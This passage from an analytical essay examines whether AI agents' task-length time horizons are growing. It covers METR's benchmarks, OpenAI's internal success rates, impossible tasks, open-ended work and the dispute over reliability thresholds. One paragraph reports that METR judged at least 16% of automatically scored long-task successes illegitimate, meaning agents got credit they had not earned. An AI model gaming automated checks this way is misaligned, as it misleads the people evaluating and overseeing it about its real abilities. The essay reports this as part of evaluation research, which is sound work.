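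Researchers also give agents requests that nobody could fulfil, because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. Impossible requests matter most at high success rates. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to score 80%, and if more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. In the fit above, removing 10% of the tasks as impossible would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon in October from 16 to 26 minutes and its 50% horizon from 2.2 to 3 hours. Naam's estimate already allows for unclear and impossible tasks, and he finds that changing the size of this allowance has little effect on his overall conclusions.

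Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may also come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction. As agents improve, people may trust them with harder jobs of the same length, and success rates would then understate progress. But people also learn what agents are good at, and if they delegate more of that work, success rates would overstate progress. According to OpenAI's September post, use for technical help and for monitoring training runs, which agents do very well, grew notably between January and August.

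To illustrate the second effect with invented numbers, suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of all other tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 30% of all tasks, the overall success rate rises from 39% to 48% even if the agents don't improve. The measured rates rose by 22 and 23 points, so a shift of this size would explain less than half of either gain.

METR's agents work unattended, whereas OpenAI's researchers can step in at any time. In the six months before the September post, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so those successes are weak evidence of what an agent can do alone. The November rates count only what agents completed on their own. That is closer to METR's test but may be too strict, because a researcher who sees an agent going wrong will probably correct it at once, and nobody finds out whether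 the agent would have noticed the mistake itself.

### Open-ended work in METR's tests

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. In the original time-horizon study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Software can pass every automated test and still be too badly organised or documented to use.

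Benchmark tasks also differ from real work in their written instructions. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes a METR task that takes human experts almost 24 hours: writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and in an ordinary company, working out what it should say would be a large part of the job. Witkin, citing METR's own list of limitations, adds that the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and that few require careful use of a scarce resource.

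Automatic scoring can also credit agents with successes they did not earn. Metavert reports that METR reviewed the runs its software had scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Counting these runs as successes would make the benchmark horizon too long, and the newest estimates depend on these long tasks.

METR's November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

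These results support the claim that performance is lower on open-ended work, but they don't show how it changes over time. A score of zero can also hide improvement. Models could get steadily better at designing evaluations for a year and still score zero because none of their designs were good enough to use.

### The dispute over the reliability bar

When METR's estimate for Mythos Preview reached the limit of its task collection in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the chart. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%. At 80% the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, and at 95% even more. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, and a chart of 50% horizons doesn't show whether models are overcoming it.

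The two time horizons METR gives for Claude Opus 4.6 show roughly how much the required success rate matters. The last two rows extend the same logistic curve to higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 5 minutes |
| 99% | about 19 seconds |

The value for 99% success is not a credible measurement, because a few failures on trivial tasks distort the curve most at high success rates. Also, if one task in a hundred has an error that makes it unsolvable, even a perfect model fails 1% of the time. METR's data therefore can't show how fast models are approaching the reliability that Marcus wants.

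How reliable a model must be depends on what happens to its failures. One of Marcus's readers points out that a 50% success rate is transformative in research, where someone checks the output and discards what doesn't work, but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. OpenAI's researchers can discard the failures. Although their agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October at the company's list prices. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Staff of an AI company are not neutral judges, and the choice was hypothetical, but such heavy use would be surprising if an 80% horizon of 16 minutes made the agents nearly useless.

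Marcus's objection is strong against the claim that AI can do 16 hours of a person's work unsupervised, but weaker against the claim that progress is exponential. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon, but it changes the shape of the trend only if the horizon at that success rate grows at a different rate. METR's data show only slightly slower growth at an 80% success rate over three years. As Marcus says, nobody has the data for success rates of 95% and above.

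### Interacting factors and simpler causes

If progress on real work turns out to be slower, the argument from degree could explain it, because messy work may involve more things that interact. A change to the software that runs a model can affect its speed, its memory use and its behaviour on several kinds of chip, and each of these may depend on the others. Monitoring a training run mostly involves comparing a few numbers with their expected values. The success rates of 25% and 79% fit this explanation.

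If this argument is right, the gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons could even widen. Suppose that each doubling of a task's length adds one interacting factor on benchmarks but two on real work, and that models learn to handle one more factor every four months. The benchmark horizon then doubles every four months and the real-work horizon every eight, as in the fourth column of the earlier table.

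None of the data test this, because neither OpenAI nor METR reports how many factors interact in a task. Agents may also fail messy tasks more often simply because those tasks have more requirements. An agent that meets each requirement 97% of the time will meet all of 20 requirements 54% of the time and all of 40 only 30% of the time, even if the requirements don't interact.

Training is another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks, and developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025). A company's internal code is also rare in public training data. A model may write poor code for OpenAI's servers because it has seen few examples, whatever the task's degree.

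METR's philosophical arguments are harder to classify. Judging an argument means weighing several considerations against each other, which may well count as high degree. But there is also no answer key to train on, and even experts disagree about the scores. The lack of feedback seems the simpler explanation, because the availability of feedback would also explain the rapid gains in mathematics, where difficult proofs surely involve many interacting facts but a computer can often check the result.
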